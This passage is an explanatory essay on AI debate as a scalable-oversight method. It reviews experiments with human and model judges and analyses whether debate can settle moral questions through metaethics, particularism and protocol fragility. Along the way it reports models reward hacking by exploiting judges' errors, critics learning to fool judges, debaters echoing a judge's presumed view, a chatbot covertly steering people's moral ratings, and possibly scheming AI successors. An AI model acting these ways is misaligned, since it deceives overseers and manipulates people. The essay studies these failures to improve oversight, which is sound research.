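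Voting did best, but the researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. When judges discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy hardly changed (from 63.0 to 62.2 percent). When people were at least 85 out of 100 confident, 75 percent of their judgments were right, compared with 61 percent overall, but only about 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

The questions were hard because the facts were obscure, and none required long reasoning. The trial therefore did not test whether people can judge the complicated arguments that theorists worry about. The researchers also assigned the debaters the statements they argued for, whereas a dishonest model that could choose its own false claim might find one that people are especially likely to believe.

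### Language models as judges

Since AI judges would probably decide most training debates, Carro and colleagues also gave the same debates to several models:

| Judge | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

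Of these changes, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The larger models had probably seen the facts in training, so debate could add little.

The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. When it started from a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. The debate mostly strengthened whatever this judge already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it started from a false belief.

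Panels of judges did not reliably solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed sides during discussion 16.5 percent of the time if they had the right answer and 8.6 percent if they had the wrong one. Carro and colleagues see this as a possible challenge to the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In panels of different models, minority judges with the wrong answer switched more often, 27.8 percent of the time compared with 11.1 percent for those with the right answer. These panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

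Debate may help an AI judge only if the debaters can spot errors that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed judges a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and had no effect on code and logic problems where the critic had no such advantage. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

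### What training does to the judge's errors

These trials measured how often judges reach the right verdict. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded by a judge will gradually learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker language model as the judge. They checked the final answers independently, so they could see when a model earned rewards without solving the problem.

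When the judge rated answers directly, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors and got worse at mathematics. Adding a critic that argued against the answers reduced this effect. With an even weaker judge, the exploitation started sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this.

This is the most encouraging experimental result, because it concerns the use for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate. But unless the training constrained the players, the critic tended to learn how to fool the judge, which fits the theory. The problems also had answers that a program can check, so a developer who cared only about such problems could reward correct answers directly, without a judge.

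### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Debate experiments usually count a judge as successful if the verdict is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, object that a judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the flaw. Suppose a program fails on empty lists, and a critic persuades the judge to reject it by falsely claiming that it fails on negative numbers. The verdict is right, but the same false objection could persuade the judge to reject a correct program.

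To make such cases visible, the researchers collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and had experts mark or describe the errors. They tested whether models could identify the specific error as well as tell that a solution was flawed. Part of the collection consists of arguments with the right verdict on whether a program is correct but the wrong account of its errors.

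Experimenters could use these annotations to interpret a drop in accuracy on harder questions. Judges may be making more mistakes without favouring either side. Or the debaters may have found that false arguments now win more often, and further training would then teach them to use more false arguments.

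## Value questions: no independent check on the answer

Carro and colleagues could report how often people judged debates correctly because they had an answer key. Historical records can show whether the United States had a market for supersonic aircraft to restrict in the 1970s, but not whether a company should report an employee who stole to pay for a child's medicine. In 2018, Irving and colleagues doubted that success with photographs of cats and dogs would carry over to moral questions, and wondered whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". They asked for experiments on value judgement and suggested starting with questions of fairness and bias. People could play the debaters, so researchers would not have to wait for better language models.

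Calling a sentiment "initially wrong" assumes a standard for judging it. In a test with photographs, the photograph is the standard. For a value question, someone has to specify the standard before a proof or an experiment can show that debate meets it.

### Experiments on moral questions

Since then, most research debates on moral questions have used language models as judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. They kept the 145 on which none of four models changed its view when the question was reworded. The four models debated these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The researchers say they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they measured persuasion instead.

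Debaters won more often when they argued for the view they already held. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But a sincere debater can be mistaken, so the result does not show that debate favors the truth. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have already shared the debaters' opinions, which would have made it easier to persuade. The judge picked the same side of a dilemma in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs strongly influenced this. Models with similar training are likely to have similar opinions.

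Two other findings are more worrying for training. When the researchers described a judge who probably disagreed with a model, the model often chose to defend the judge's presumed view instead of its own. It rarely changed sides without such a description. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six model pairings.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied a more cooperative kind of debate, in which models try to agree on who is to blame in an everyday conflict. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. They told each model that its "number one priority is to determine the correct verdict", although there was no list of correct verdicts.

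When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, they disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of these. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so in at least 284 of the 290 the models settled on its original answer. GPT-4.1 may usually have been right, or it may only have tended to keep its answers whether or not they were right. The second explanation has some support, because GPT-4.1 tended to conform to verdicts it had already seen when the models answered in turn, so how firmly it kept to an answer depended on the protocol.

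Most trials with human judges have used factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers subjects on which people disagree strongly, such as COVID-19, but uses claims with known answers. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time. Calculating such a percentage for the Reddit dilemmas would require first deciding what makes a verdict on blame correct.

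### Which problem a given judge decides

The 2018 theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, does not fill this gap. Theorem 1 starts with a problem in PSPACE and states that "we can choose a polynomial time judge" for which optimal play solves it. For a judge H, let D(H) be the set of questions on which Alice, arguing for yes, wins if both debaters play optimally. The theorem is then:

for every problem L in PSPACE, there is a judge H such that D(H) = L.

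With people, the judge comes first, and D(H) is whatever problem that judge decides. Suppose value questions have right answers, and let V be the set of questions for which the right answer is yes. If V is in PSPACE, some judge decides it. But developers need D(H) = V for the particular people they hired, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

The 2018 holiday debate shows the difference. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob can win by naming a better place whenever Alice's choice is not the best. The winning answer is the warmest destination if the judge prefers warmer places, and the cheapest if the judge prefers cheaper ones. The debate finds the judge's preferred destination in both cases, but it doesn't show whether warmth or price matters more.

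A third judge might prefer Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Bali. If these are the only destinations, Bob can always name one that this judge prefers to Alice's. He wins every debate, even though no destination is best by this judge's preferences.

This is true of any debate with a limited number of statements, a finite list of possible statements and a judge who always answers yes or no. At the last turn, the speaker either has a winning statement or does not, which determines who wins from every position one move from the end. The same reasoning then applies two moves from the end, and so on back to the start. For a debate with two statements, exactly one of these is true:

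- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes, so Alice can force a win.
- ∀x ∃y H(q, x, y) = no, so Bob can force a win.

The argument does not depend on what q means, so one of the debaters would have a winning strategy even if q were a meaningless question, such as whether Tuesday is heavier than blue.

As a partial remedy, Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska does not offset with some incomparable advantage of its own. This helps if the judge can recognize questions that have no answer, but the judge might be wrong about that too. Developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but Irving and colleagues concede that developers might not notice if she failed to plead ignorance when she should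 have.

### Ten years for one person or one year for twelve

Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to give one patient ten more years of life, or twelve other patients one more year each. Everybody agrees on these figures. Alice argues for treating the twelve and Bob for treating the one. One judge adds up the years gained. Another tries to minimize the largest loss that any single person would suffer.

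| | Treat the one | Treat the twelve | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total years gained | 10 | 12 | Alice, if the judge sums |
| Largest loss to any one person | 1 year | 10 years | Bob, if the judge puts the largest loss first |

Before the summing judge, Alice says that her choice gains 12 years and Bob's gains 10. Bob can challenge any of the 13 prognoses, but they are all true, so she wins. Before the other judge, Bob says that one patient loses ten years if the twelve are treated, but nobody loses more than one year if the one is treated. Alice cannot refute this, so he wins. Neither debater has lied or missed a better move, and each judge has applied a rule correctly.

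The safeguards from earlier sections would not expose a fault in either debate. Both arguments still hold if there are small errors. If one of the twelve would gain nothing, the total is still 11 years, and if the single patient would gain only five years, that is still the largest loss. The size of the problem does not matter either. With twelve million patients in the second group, Alice could defend her total by repeatedly halving the group, as in the debate about primes, and would reach a single patient after 24 steps. The same method works for the largest loss, because the largest loss in a group is the larger of the largest losses in its two halves.

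It is hard to dismiss either judge as incompetent, since philosophers have defended both ways of judging. Utilitarians add up benefits across people, while contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon compare the objections that individuals could raise one by one. Each rule has consequences that many people reject. Ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes, so the summing judge would let one patient lose ten years to give six million people an extra minute each. The other judge would let a billion people lose a year each to spare one person from losing ten.

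A developer could also easily miss the difference between the two judges in testing. Both would treat the one patient if the second group had nine patients or fewer. A developer who tested only such cases would find that the judges always agreed, and would learn nothing about which to use when the group has twelve.

Irving and colleagues thought that debate might work once judges were above some threshold of ability, and suggested majority votes as one way to reach it. Here the two judges are equally able but differ in what they count. If 55 percent of people would sum, a panel of 1,001 people chosen at random would vote for the twelve about 99.9 percent of the time. The vote would turn a modest majority into a nearly certain verdict without giving any new reason to think summing is right. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*,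 notes more generally that the usual description of alignment leaves open whose values are the target.

The debaters could also argue about the rule itself. Bob could ask a summing judge about the six million minutes. A program would keep applying its rule, but a person might abandon it, and Alice could then bring up the billion people and perhaps win that person back. Irving and colleagues regard such swings as a sign that debate is failing if they continue to the end. Experimenters can detect them without an answer key by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. However, this check only detects instability, and two judges who never waver can still disagree.

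How to interpret this disagreement depends on what "correct" means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, describes the question of what human values are as under-examined. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about, offers at least three answers that matter for debate.

### If value truths do not depend on the judge

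Moral realists hold that some value claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right about the hospital, at least one of the two judges gives the wrong answer. Soundness then has its ordinary meaning, that a false value claim loses if the honest debater plays well. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes criminal trials in similar terms. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and no rules of procedure can guarantee a correct verdict.

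On this view, nobody can directly measure how accurate debate is about values. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people want to use debate where there is no other source of truth, since otherwise they could train a model on that source directly. But without such a source, they cannot tell whether the debate gave the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore recommend starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges cannot, then moving on to harder ones.

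They also suggest a test that requires knowing only part of the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. Experimenters could have people debate each résumé and see whether the gap between the two groups shrinks.

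Such a test can show that a judge is biased, but passing it proves little, because a judge who rejected every applicant would show no gap. In the hospital case, the corresponding requirement is that swapping two patients' names should not change the decision, and both judges meet it.

A realist can reply that the lack of an answer key shows only that people don't know the truth, not that there is none. Scientists test instruments where they can check the readings, then use them where they can't. Similarly, a few moral claims, such as that torturing someone for amusement is wrong, may be secure enough to serve as test questions. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, makes a similar assumption that a model's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can recognize it immediately. The agenda also lists "moral blind spots" among the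 causes of human error, which would make little sense without some such standard.

The comparison with instruments works only if the judge's errors are similar in both places. An old worry is that moral judgments fail this condition. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection strongly influenced what people value, and that if there are independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led people towards them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that human values developed under pressure for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and concludes that AI should not be aligned to aggregated human preferences. If that is right, a debate could reproduce people's preferences perfectly and still give bad answers. But someone would have to decide which preferences are flaws, and that is also a value judgment.

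Irving and Askell distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective and universal sense. They leave open whether any actions are objectively good, but write that either way, objective goodness is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

### If human judgments define the right answer

The theorems about oracles use a different standard. As Zhang and colleagues note, human judgments define what is correct in these theorems, so the right answer is whatever the full procedure M would output. The proofs establish soundness in the sense that the debate gives the same result as running M in full. This holds for value questions as well as factual ones, provided that the proofs' other assumptions hold.

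Researchers can also test this. They could choose a procedure with 50 human judgments, have people make all 50, and compare the result with the verdict of a debate that used only one judgment. They would not need a theory of ethics to score the experiment. In the hospital example, a procedure that sums should favour the twelve, and a procedure that puts the largest loss first should favour the one. Debate would be working if it reproduced both results.

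The drawback is that the procedure can never be wrong. If everyone on a panel gives less weight to the lives of foreigners, then giving them less weight is correct. The correct answer also depends on which procedure is chosen. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments, models judged the same dilemmas differently depending on whether they answered together or in turn. If the procedure defines what is correct, neither arrangement gave wrong verdicts, and people would have to choose between them on other grounds.

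Constructivists in ethics accept a version of this view. They hold that no moral truth exists apart from what a suitable procedure or standpoint would yield. Rawls gives the example of gambling, where any distribution of money that results from fair bets, freely entered, is fair because there is no separate standard for who should have won. Some everyday norms also seem to work this way. Irving and Askell mention a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. The right response may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another.

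Rawls also requires players to actually carry out the fair game. Showing that a fair game could have led to a distribution of money does not justify it. But debate is meant to avoid carrying out the full procedure, so a debate could correctly predict what a panel of citizens would have decided and still lack the authority of their actual decision. A defender can answer that such predictions are often good enough, as when a doctor follows the probable wishes of an unconscious patient.

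Debate theorists do not hold consistently to this standard either. Irving (2025) explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the models depend on the assumption that running the whole procedure with human answers would give a safe result. Irving considers this assumption too strong, so the protocol for systematic errors lets Bob overrule some of the answers. That makes sense only if something other than people's actual answers determines what is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on the same idea when it requires human input that reliably rewards correct answers.

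### If the right answer is what the judge would endorse on reflection

A third standard allows judges to be wrong without relying on truths that nobody could accept. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person. Irving and Askell define alignment similarly. For them, the right answer is the one a person would give after learning to avoid known biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as necessary. They call this a reflective equilibrium.

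Debate is sound by this standard if it can never lead the judge to choose an answer that he or she would reject after ideal reflection. The hospital's summing judge might be wrong even by his or her own standards, if learning more about the patients or considering the six million minutes would permanently change the judge's mind.

Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, but researchers can take steps towards it. They can give people more time and information, let them hear the best arguments on each side, and see whether their verdicts stop changing. They can also vary the order of the arguments. If people reach the same verdict after hearing the arguments in different orders, that is some evidence that a stable answer exists.

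A person's agreement at the end of a conversation is much weaker evidence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated immoral events from 1 to 9. The chatbot presented itself as a neutral ethics coach, but its hidden instructions were to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down. It was supposed to do this through questions and comparisons, without stating the direction, and to let people who changed their opinion summarize their reasons. As the title indicates, the effects lasted. Someone who moved from 3 to 5 and someone who moved from 7 to 5 could both have said they had thought the matter through, although the direction of the push depended only on their starting rating.

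*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar design. Older adults judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five in two versions of the trolley problem. They then read logical, AI-written arguments against whichever judgment they had given, and judged again. Afterwards the researchers told them that the dilemmas had no correct answers. People in such an experiment could change their minds because of reflection or mere persuasion, and counting the changes does not distinguish the two. Two opposed debaters should be less one-sided than a single chatbot, but the advantage of speaking second in Carro and colleagues' experiments suggests that opposition alone does not remove the effects of mere persuasion, at least for an AI judge.

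The deeper difficulty is that a person may not have a single reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that each person contains a perfectly rational being hidden by an error-prone psychology. If one course of reflection would lead a judge to add up the gains and losses, and another would lead the same judge to give priority to the largest loss, ideal reflection does not settle what to do with the drug.

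Irving and Askell accept that people and cultures would still disagree even after reflection, but they argue that an aligned system does not have to resolve every disagreement. When it recognizes that a question depends on disputed values, it can choose an action that is reasonable on every side of the dispute, or wait while people deliberate further. They hope that waiting is usually safe, since it leaves the world much as it would be without powerful AI. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to release a risky new technology, but waiting would save nobody if the hospital's drug were about to expire. Irving and Askell acknowledge such cases with the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who must swerve one way or the other.

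### Can anyone measure how often people are wrong?

The protocol for systematic errors reduces these difficulties to one number, ε, the largest fraction of human answers that Bob may overrule. Developers need to know how large ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no source of true answers to compare with the human ones.

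Irving gave two responses. The first was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as teams with greater expertise and more time. Comparing ordinary answers with these better ones gives "some purchase on ε" if developers also know which distribution of questions matters, though Irving considers that hard to know.

A simple inequality shows how much. If ordinary judges disagree with the expert team on 8 percent of questions, then

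ε ≤ 8 percent + the team's own error rate.

There may be good reason to think that the team's error rate is small for questions about drug doses, but it is unknown for the hospital's choice between patients. A team whose members all decide by summing would catch every mistake in the addition, but if summing is wrong, they would all repeat that error every time and never disagree about it. Irving's method does better if the right answer is the one an ideal judge would reach on reflection, because a well-informed team with plenty of time at least roughly approximates such a judge. If the team's answers define what is correct, its error rate is zero.

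Irving's second answer was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. A larger ε protects against more human errors but leaves Alice with fewer claims she can defend. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing" but expects to need it for many safety settings. It gives the greatest protection that still leaves a useful system, which may be less than people need. For example, if the system stops working at an ε of 3 percent but people are wrong about 5 percent of the time, the chosen ε will be too low. In ethics, developers would also need a standard of correctness to recognize progress.

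Wei Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human judges, and ε is measured against all programs. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this analogy. The analogy is an extreme case of the problem described earlier, in which an ε measured against ordinary questions lets Bob defeat every claim. The hospital's choice would have the same problem if ε were measured against all the moral judgments people make.

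Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a particular direction. Dearnaley would like AI systems to study human values, including the errors people make in reporting them, and to use the results to build better-aligned successors. The first system would have to be close enough to aligned for this process to improve matters. Dearnaley also asked whether the process would have one stable end point or several, and how people would choose among several. The two hospital judges could be two such end points, since each is consistent and makes no mistakes by its own standard.

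## Value questions: no formally specified judge

Each of the two hospital judges follows a rule that would fit in a line of code, but few people judge moral questions by a rule they could write down. The theorems partly allow for this, because they treat human judgment as an oracle whose workings nobody has to know. But the oracle only answers the small questions at the end of a debate, and somebody also has to specify how those answers combine into a verdict.

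### What the theorems need from a judge

Li and colleagues are the most explicit about what a protocol of this kind requires:

1. The answers are fixed. A question gets the same answer whichever debate led to it. (Some protocols let answers vary at random, but the probability of a yes must still be fixed.)
2. The leaf judgments are easier than the original question. Otherwise breaking it up achieves nothing.
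3. Everyone agrees on the aggregator before the debate starts. It must give the right answer to a claim whenever it receives the right answers to the sub-claims.
4. The argument is stable, so that a few wrong answers do not reverse the conclusion.

People must also be able to check easily that the sub-claims settle the claim. The aggregator can reject the way a debater splits up a question, and that debater then loses at once. A valid argument therefore does not help Alice if people cannot see that it is valid.

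### Considerations that add up

Some value questions fit this description well. Suppose a family asks whether a grandfather should move in with them. Alice lists eight considerations, scores each from −10 to 10, gets a total of 9 and says yes. One consideration is that the grandfather would see his grandchildren every day. Alice scored it at 8, and Bob thinks that is too high. The judge looks only at that score, and Alice loses if Bob is right.

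Irving and colleagues suggest a way to combine different lines of evidence. One debater, Alice, summarizes all the evidence, the other, Bob, challenges any part of the summary, and they continue until they disagree about a single consideration. They write that this "works perfectly" when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it may not give the right result in general. Weak considerations need not cause trouble if the debaters state how confident they are in each point, because Bob can then attack a weak one only if Alice overstated it.

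The procedure assumes that each consideration has a score of its own, which the judge can assess without thinking about the other seven.

### When a promise does not count

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons have fixed scores. He defends moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles. Its core, he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. He thinks this is true of reasons in general. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

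Suppose Ana has promised to lend her cousin her car. The promise counts 5 in favour and the inconvenience counts 2 against, so she should lend it. Then it turns out that the cousin extorted the promise with a threat. In Dancy's view, the threat stops the promise from being a reason at all, rather than simply adding a reason on the other side, so the total falls from 3 to −2.

No fixed score for extortion gives this result in every case. A score of −5 would cancel the promise about the car. But if the cousin had extorted a smaller promise, worth 1 point, to lend an umbrella, the same −5 would leave 4 points against lending it, when the promise should merely have stopped counting. Multiplication works where addition fails. If e is 1 when someone extorted the promise and 0 otherwise, the promise contributes

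(its usual score) × (1 − e).

People could agree on that formula before a debate. But a promise may also fail to count because keeping it would be immoral, so the formula needs another factor. Dancy thinks this process of adding factors "has no obvious stopping point". His examples include a promise not to keep one's next three promises.

This is only a small problem for the original, informal version of debate, which suits open-ended lists of exceptions. Alice does not need to give a complete list, and Bob only has to find one item on it. If Alice says that Ana promised, Bob can win by naming an exception that the judge recognizes, though Alice may have an answer, for example that Ana freely repeated the promise a month later.

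Holism causes more trouble for protocols in which a person sees only the last question. Suppose that question is whether Ana's promise counts in favour of lending the car. If it comes with the whole story, the person has to think about nearly everything that bears on the original question, so answering it is hardly any easier than answering the original. If it comes without the story, the person will probably say yes, which is wrong if the cousin extorted the promise. If the debaters decide how much of the story to include, they can influence the answer.

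A judge can be predictable without following principles. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* compares two imaginary people who both behave predictably. Gerry does so because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Patty could serve as an oracle, as long as she hears each case in full. But her skill does not provide an aggregator, because an aggregator is a general rule about how sub-claims bear on a verdict.

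### Principles as aggregators

Philosophers have argued about whether such a rule exists, though not with debate in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a "combinatorial function" that Selim Berker defined in 2007. It is in effect an aggregator, which takes all the reasons in a situation and the direction in which each counts, and returns whether an action is right or wrong. Berker argues that particularists must deny that anyone could express this function in finite terms. If they are right, nobody could agree on it before a debate. But Berker thinks their position undermines itself, because it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means without a finite account of how reasons combine.

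Others reply that holism is compatible with rules, as the formula for extorted promises suggests. Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that reasons and their exceptions may follow a pattern that people could write down. McKeever and Ridge also argue that wise people could judge new cases reliably only if the relevant considerations and exceptions were finite in number. Critics answer that this overestimates how well even wise people judge entirely new cases. This objection matters for debate because debaters who train against a judge may well raise questions that nobody has faced before.

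Some philosophers, including Brad Hooker, would build the exceptions into the reason. The full reason would then be that Ana promised freely, to do something harmless, and so on. If the description is complete, this reason always counts in favour of keeping the promise, and adding up the reasons may work again. But someone has to check every part of the description, and such a detailed reason may seldom apply to a second case.

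In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed a short list of duties, such as keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts for something, but Ross gave no formula for weighing them against each other. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) defends one such principle, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. If Ross is right, debate could establish that an action breaks a promise and that this counts against it, but the overall verdict would still depend on judgment. A strict ranking of the duties would provide a rule for combining them into a verdict, but whoever uses the ranking has to defend it.

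John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is one way to look for a suitable judge. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises either until they fit together. If this succeeds, the principles can serve as the aggregator and the settled judgments as the oracle's answers. However, the person would have to finish before the debate starts, because the theorems do not cover a judge who changes principles during the debate.

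Rawls's method also raises doubt about whether leaf judgments are easier. In a debate, the leaf judgments determine the conclusion, but in reflective equilibrium the conclusion can also count against the judgments that led to it. Someone may agree that benefits add up and still reject what follows for the six million people who would each gain a minute. That person is surer about the whole case than about the principles, and so will revise a principle.

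### Goods with no common scale

Even if every consideration always counts in the same direction, there may be no way to put a number on each one. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet when neither tastes better to you. Someone then improves the pie by adding whipped cream, but it still tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would have been better than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, although neither was better.

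Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks many important choices are like this, such as whether to become a philosopher or a lawyer. Missing information doesn't explain the dessert case, because you are the authority on how the desserts taste to you. Some philosophers say instead that it is indeterminate which option is better. In either case, assigning each option a single number misrepresents the judgments.

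Two goods can lack a common unit and still be comparable. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. Debate can use such comparisons. In the game where Bob wins by naming a better option, he can beat plain pie by naming pie with cream, but he has nothing better to name against pie with cream or sorbet. The debate therefore correctly rules out plain pie, but a user who sees only Alice's opening answer, sorbet, will not learn that pie with cream would also have won.

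Longer arguments are riskier. Suppose the judge has to choose between "better", "worse" and "equal", and says "equal" when neither option is better. Alice can then argue as follows:

- The plain pie and the sorbet are equally good.
- The sorbet and the pie with cream are equally good.
- Therefore the plain pie and the pie with cream are equally good.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the two premises for anything numbers can measure, and the judge accepts both. Bob cannot win by disputing either premise, so he would have to convince everyone that the rules need a fourth answer.

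### Considerations that overlap

Adding up considerations also fails when they overlap. Suppose Alice's list for the family includes both that the grandfather would be less lonely and that he would see his grandchildren every day. These are partly the same benefit, so adding them counts some of it twice.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious version of this problem in AI safety research. In its example, an AI system has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the odds that the successor is safe start out even, and each paper alone would double them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.1 percent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they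 may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds are then about 2 to 1, and the risk is about 33 percent.

Stability does not prevent this error. Each paper provides some evidence, so Bob finds no false sub-claim to dispute. The mistake is in the aggregator, which treats the papers as independent. Comparing papers in pairs does not always reveal the connection. If you toss two fair coins and also note whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but those two together determine the third. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues conclude that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine evidence of this kind.

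Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that splitting up research questions always makes them easier. Many research tasks are "fuzzy", in that they have no clear criteria for success. This is a problem only when human judgment is also systematically wrong, since people can recognize a bus in a picture without being able to say exactly how. A debate about whether a system is safe may end with the question of how relevant a certain experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the task up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true is, for Bowkis and colleagues, an open question.

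They write about research, but moral judgments can overlap in the same way. If a single belief acquired in childhood leads someone to judge twenty cases alike, the twenty judgments are hardly better evidence for that belief than one would be. Science has a partial remedy, because later experiments can expose a shared mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and then the theory of relativity led them to abandon it. It is unclear what experiment could expose a mistake in how people weigh moral reasons.

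### Rules that a single breach violates

Many people think that some actions are wrong however much good they do. On one such view, an action is permissible only if it breaks none of q constraints, such as those against killing, theft and deceit. Everyone could agree on this aggregator in advance, but it is as fragile as the earlier argument that needed all 99 of its sub-claims. Li and colleagues do not apply their measure of fragility, the fractional block sensitivity ρ, to moral constraints, but doing so takes only a short derivation.

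Alice says that the action is permissible, so she answers "not broken" for all q constraints. Reversing any one answer would reverse the verdict. Each constraint is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of at least 1:

t₁ ≥ 1, t₂ ≥ 1, …, t_q ≥ 1, so ρ = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q ≥ q.

Weights of exactly 1 are enough, because every sensitive block contains at least one constraint. Hence ρ = q.

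If one of 12 constraints is breached, a random check finds the breach with probability 1/12. Bob would need 53 independent runs to find it with 99 percent probability, whereas checking every constraint takes 12 judgments. If each constraint in turn depends on 12 conditions, he would need 661 runs, compared with 144 judgments for a complete check. If the questions are all different and human judgment is a black box, Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that any method that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 142 judgments in this case, so the protocol gains nothing over checking everything.

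Rearranging the argument does not help. Alice could meet a limit of 4 on ρ by putting the 12 constraints into three groups of four, but this takes two rounds, and Bob's chance is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, as before. Taking the majority answer of five people on each constraint does not help either, as with the contract that had to pass 1,000 checks, because three false answers out of 60 are then enough to hide a breach, and ρ rises from 12 to 20.

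Certifying that an action is forbidden takes much less work than certifying that it is permitted, because ρ is only 1 for an argument that names a single breach.

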